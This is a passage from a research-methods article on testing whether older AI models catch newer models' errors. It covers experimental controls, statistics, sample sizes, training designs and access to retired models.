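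Cacioli estimates that three answers per question give fairly reliable scores. Ideally, every model would also use the same temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but this is no longer possible across Claude generations. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept only the default temperature, and the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface removed the setting. Researchers would have to run each of these models at its default and report how much its answers vary.

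A checker's results also vary from run to run. In three sets of reviews in Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. The 56.7% that Opus and GPT-5.4 found together came from their best combination of runs, and their worst found 44.7%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) repeated each judgment five times on a subset of flawed arguments. Models had the most trouble detecting missing premises, and their results on these changed from one attempt to the next.

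A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a checker that flags everything detects every error. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check advanced mathematics. It labelled nearly everything as correct, so it raised few false alarms but couldn't identify stronger models' errors.

The change in accuracy also depends on how the newer model revises the flagged answers. Suppose the newer model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. The older model flags 20 of those errors and 57 correct answers, and the newer model reconsiders all 77. If it fixes eight errors and changes five correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.3%. If a majority vote over three attempts by the newer model reaches 95.5% at the same cost, the vote is the better choice, even though the older model caught 40% of the errors.

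Experiments that give reviewers equal budgets should measure those budgets in price or computing power. Song gave each pair of reviewers the same number of calls, but one call to a large model can cost many times as much as one to a small model.

### What each control separates

An older model may catch errors for reasons unrelated to its age. Each control in the table tests one of these reasons.

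| Checker to compare with the older model | Possible reason for the older model's success |
|---|---|
| The newer model, run again | Any second attempt would catch the error |
| A recent small model, as accurate as the older one | Any weaker model would do as well |
| A current model from another family | Any model with a different origin would do as well |
| A retrained copy of the newer model | Chance differences in training are enough |

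The newer model may raise fewer false alarms when it checks its own work. *Hard2Verify* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. If researchers counted only false alarms, the newer model could therefore look like the better checker of its own solutions.

The small model controls for accuracy, because a less accurate checker disagrees with the newer model more often, and so flags more of its answers, whatever the checker's age. Researchers should match the small model's accuracy to the older model's on a separate set of questions, since a model chosen for its score on the main test may have got that score by luck. They should also avoid a small model distilled from the newer one, which may have learned its errors.

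The experiment needs more than one matched model, because equally accurate models can differ a lot in how well they detect another model's errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with accuracies of 67% and 66%, to check answers from OLMo 7B. One measure of disagreement separated OLMo's right and wrong answers with a score of 0.71 for Llama and 0.81 for Mistral, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

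A current model from another family may be more capable as well as different in origin, and Song couldn't tell which of these explained GPT-5.4's results. Adding an older model from that family would help, because researchers could then compare old and new checkers within both families. They could also estimate question difficulty better by using results from a wide range of other models, as Jo and colleagues advise.

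Retrained copies are the hardest control to obtain, since developers rarely release them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of each of five small language models, changing only the random seed. They measured agreement between copies with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two science tests. With four equally popular options, two copies would then disagree on about 37% of questions. These models have at most 410 million parameters, and larger ones may agree more.

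Models with similar accuracy can get different questions right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which two fine-tuned copies are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction on only 20% of the test. That is the lowest overlap possible at this accuracy.

### The selection trap

An older model can correctly answer questions that a newer one missed without having any ability the newer one lacks. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On 1,000 questions, the newer model fails about 500, and the older one gets about 250 of those right. The newer model would also get about 250 right if it answered those 500 questions again, because its first failures were due to chance.

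Real models make some errors by chance and others consistently. The next table shows one way the original results for 1,000 questions could have arisen.

| Newer model's behaviour | Questions | Older model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 700 | Right on 570 |
| Right half the time | 200 | Right half the time, independently |
| Always wrong | 100 | Right on 30 |

In a single run, the newer model makes 200 errors, of which 100 are reliable, meaning they recur on every run, and 100 are due to chance. The older model is right on 30 of the reliable errors and about 50 of the chance errors, so its coverage is 40%, as before. A second run of the newer model would be right on about 50 of the 200, or 25%. Of the errors the older model catches, rerunning the newer model enough times could correct all but the 30 reliable ones.

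Asking the newer model each question several times reduces the problem. If researchers count only questions that it gets wrong three times in a row, about 125 remain. The older model is right on 34% of them, and a fourth attempt by the newer model would be right on 10%. With more attempts, the older model's figure approaches 30%, its true accuracy on the questions that the newer model reliably gets wrong.

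Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that a model will always fail a question. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to 28%, by a standard 95% interval. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that this upper limit is still about 11% after 30 failures in a row, and that it takes 157 to bring it below 2.4%. A more practical method is to run the newer model once to find its errors, then run both models again on those questions to see which gets them right.

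### How many questions the experiment needs

Coverage is a share of the newer model's errors, so its precision depends on the number of errors, not the number of questions. For an expected coverage c and a margin of error m, with 95% confidence:

errors needed = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ m²

Estimating a coverage near 40% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 1,024 errors (3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0009). A newer model that gets 5% of questions wrong would need to answer about 20,500 questions to make that many errors.

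| Margin of error | Errors needed | Questions if 20% are wrong | Questions if 5% are wrong | Questions if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 1,024 | 5,100 | 20,500 | 102,000 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 1,800 | 7,400 | 37,000 |
| ±10 points | 92 | 460 | 1,800 | 9,200 |

The test has to be larger when the newer model is better, because a better model makes fewer errors. Qwen3 made about 82 errors on GSM8K, so its predecessor's coverage of 38% has a margin of error of more than 10 points. HumanEval is smaller, and Sheng and Lu found only 10 to 17 negative flips per update on it. A count of 10 is compatible with an expected number from about 5 to 18.

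Comparing the older model with a control requires a paired analysis. Both check the same answers, and only the errors that exactly one of them catches affect the result. Ku and Siddiqui recommend this over checking whether separate confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the older model alone catches 15% of the errors, the control alone catches 10%, and both catch another 25%. Detecting that five-point difference with 80% probability takes about 780 errors, or about 15,600 questions if 5% of the answers are wrong.

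Testing the general claim that older models catch newer ones' errors requires several pairs of models from several developers. Even 20,500 questions can't make up for having only one pair. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly with different seeds and found that the resulting variation was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. A precise coverage figure for one pair could therefore have been quite different if the developer had trained either model again. Extra attempts at one question also can't replace extra questions, because they all reflect the difficulty of that question.

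### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Each checker can judge about 2,000 answers instead of 20,500 without a serious loss of precision. The newer model still has to answer all 20,500 questions. Its 1,024 errors are enough to estimate the detection rate, and a random sample of 1,000 correct answers is enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within 3 percentage points. When calculating the change in accuracy, the errors and the correct answers have to be weighted by their shares of the original 20,500.

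Researchers can also write questions that the newer model is likely to get wrong. If it fails half of them, about 2,050 questions produce the required 1,024 errors. But coverage on difficult questions may differ from coverage on ordinary ones. Keeping only questions that the newer model failed in a trial would also introduce selection bias. If both models had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, such a test would show the newer model scoring zero and the older one 50%. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the questions with an unrelated model and then running both models afresh, but the test would still lack ordinary questions.

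Planting errors, as Song did, is cheaper again, but planted mistakes may differ from natural ones.

When expert grading is the main expense, the experts could grade every question on which the two models disagree and a random tenth of the rest. In the example where the models disagree on 308 questions and give the same wrong answer on 72, this cuts the grading from 1,000 questions to about 377. However, the random tenth would contain only about seven of the 72 matching errors, which are the hardest to find without expert grading. The estimate of 72 would have a margin of error of about 50, and the estimated coverage could range from 32% to 53%.

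### A training experiment with eight conditions

A checking experiment can show whether older models help, but not which part of the newer model's training caused the errors they catch. To find out, researchers could train small models from one open corpus, such as FineWeb. They would first train a predecessor on pages that score at least 2 for educational value, and then train successors with each of three changes switched on or off:

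- **Distillation.** Text written by the predecessor replaces part of the successor's training data.
- **A tighter filter.** The minimum score for a page rises from 2 to 3.
- **Benchmark optimisation.** The researchers train the successor on practice questions for a few chosen tests and keep the version that scores best.

Three switches give eight combinations, and three seeds for each make 24 runs. The predecessor should also have three versions, one for each seed, which brings the total to 27. Researchers could then see whether a student repeats mistakes that only its own teacher makes, as the jet classifiers did. All the models should be the same size and train on the same amount of text, so that a successor with every switch off is a retrained copy of the predecessor and provides the noise floor.

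| Hypothesis | Shared errors, compared with the noise floor | Negative flips, compared with the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation passes on mistakes | More, especially mistakes specific to the student's teacher | Fewer |
| A tighter filter leaves gaps | Somewhat more on the topics it removes | Many more on those topics |
| Benchmark optimisation fixes only what the tests cover | Fewer on tested kinds of question, no change elsewhere | Fewer on tested kinds, no change or more elsewhere |
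| Difficulty and chance explain everything | No change | No change |

The tighter filter adds shared errors as well as negative flips, even though only the successor has the gap, because the successor now fails on more of the questions that the predecessor finds hard. In the earlier example of 50 questions that depend on removed text, the successor made 40 errors, and the predecessor was right on 28 of those questions and wrong on 12. If the successor had read the text too, it would have made only 15 errors, and the predecessor would have been right on about 10 of those questions and wrong on about 5.

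A clearer test compares the predecessor with a second successor that has the same tight filter. In this example, the predecessor is right on 70% of the first successor's errors, while the second successor is right on only 20%. If the two did equally well in a real experiment, the filter would not have given the older model any advantage as a checker.

Combining the switches also shows how the changes affect each other. For example, a predecessor that was trained on the removed text may pass some of it on through distillation, which would partly close the gap. Testing one change at a time would miss this. The design is also efficient, because each switch's effect is estimated by comparing 12 runs with 12 others.

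Earlier work suggests that three seeds may be enough to measure average scores. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used three seeds for each of 96 training configurations and found that most results depended little on the seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. If copies in the 24-run experiment varied as little, the experiment would measure each switch's effect on average accuracy to within about 0.2 points. But flips on individual questions would vary more, and the three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model differed by 1.6 points on one grammar test.

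A well-funded academic group could probably afford this experiment. Training 27 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each would take 2.7 trillion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeating every configuration was too expensive. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the 27 smaller models would need slightly less compute than those experiments did.

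The experiment could cost about a third as much if distillation and benchmark optimisation happened only in post-training. Researchers would then pretrain three predecessors, three successors with the loose filter and three with the tight one, and make four versions of each successor. But they would have to estimate the filter's effect from only three pretraining runs per filter. They should also repeat the post-training with several seeds. In studies of BERT, changing the fine-tuning seed changed more predictions than changing the pretraining seed, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

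Using small models limits what either version of the experiment can show. van der Wal and colleagues' models did no better than guessing on several of the harder tests, so the questions would have to be easy. Models this small also judge written solutions poorly, so the experiment would measure shared errors and coverage, but not how well a large model checks another model's work.

### Which open models already exist

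Researchers could begin with the PolyPythias models, which are already trained. The release includes the training data in order and about 7,000 checkpoints, with ten runs at each model size. Researchers could treat a smaller size as the older generation and a larger size as the newer one, which gives 100 pairs of runs for a single upgrade. Ten runs are also enough to estimate how often each recipe fails on each question, as software reliability theory requires. All the runs use the same corpus, so they can't show the effects of changing a data filter or a teacher model.

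Two of the series' 50 training runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in training loss and unusual scores. At that rate, a set of 24 runs would have about a 62% chance of including at least one such run. With only three seeds per condition, one bad run could distort a result, so researchers should decide beforehand how they will identify bad runs from the training loss.

Researchers could test the filter with DataDecide, which has 1-billion-parameter models and, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes, more than one run for the same data recipe. They could compare the answers of models trained on different recipes and use the differences between repeated runs as the noise floor. Olmo 3 is also open and much more capable, but it doesn't include a full set of repeated runs. Another project has ten larger models based on Llama 2 7B and trained with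 different seeds. These would be useful too, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the models' intermediate checkpoints are not public. None of these series covers all eight conditions, so someone would still have to train the distilled and benchmark-optimised models.

### Getting access to retired models

Providers may retire commercial models before anyone can test them against their successors. Ku and Siddiqui report that three providers retired 22 models a median of about 16 months after release. Five of the models lasted two years or more.

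Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unavailable on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model that one developer now prefers for auditing code, is due to shut down on 1 April 2027. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

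A provider's recommended replacement can't substitute for the missing model. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends in its place, on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those GPT-OSS declined what Llama had approved. They ran with different output limits and reasoning settings, which may explain part of the difference. But repeating the same case three times with the same model changed its decision in only about 2% of cases.

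The law doesn't guarantee access either. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires them to keep the model itself available.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic voluntarily promises to keep the weights (the parameters) of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Preserved weights help outside researchers only if the company runs the model for them, which it does for one retired model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the model is available to paying users of Anthropic's app and, on request, through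 the API, but doesn't promise the same for other models.

Users have asked OpenAI for similar assurances. A coalition campaigning for GPT-4o wants the company to release the model's weights, or at least promise not to delete them, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI had not responded by October 2026.

Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a volunteer network that shares copies of such models, especially those most at risk of disappearing. Researchers can therefore run experiments on these models later, but they have to test closed models while both generations are still available.

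Researchers can preserve part of a closed model's value as a checker by having it answer a large private set of questions before its developer retires it. They can then calculate the retired model's coverage for any later model that answers the same questions. But they can't collect its verdicts on a later model's solutions in advance, because those solutions don't exist yet.
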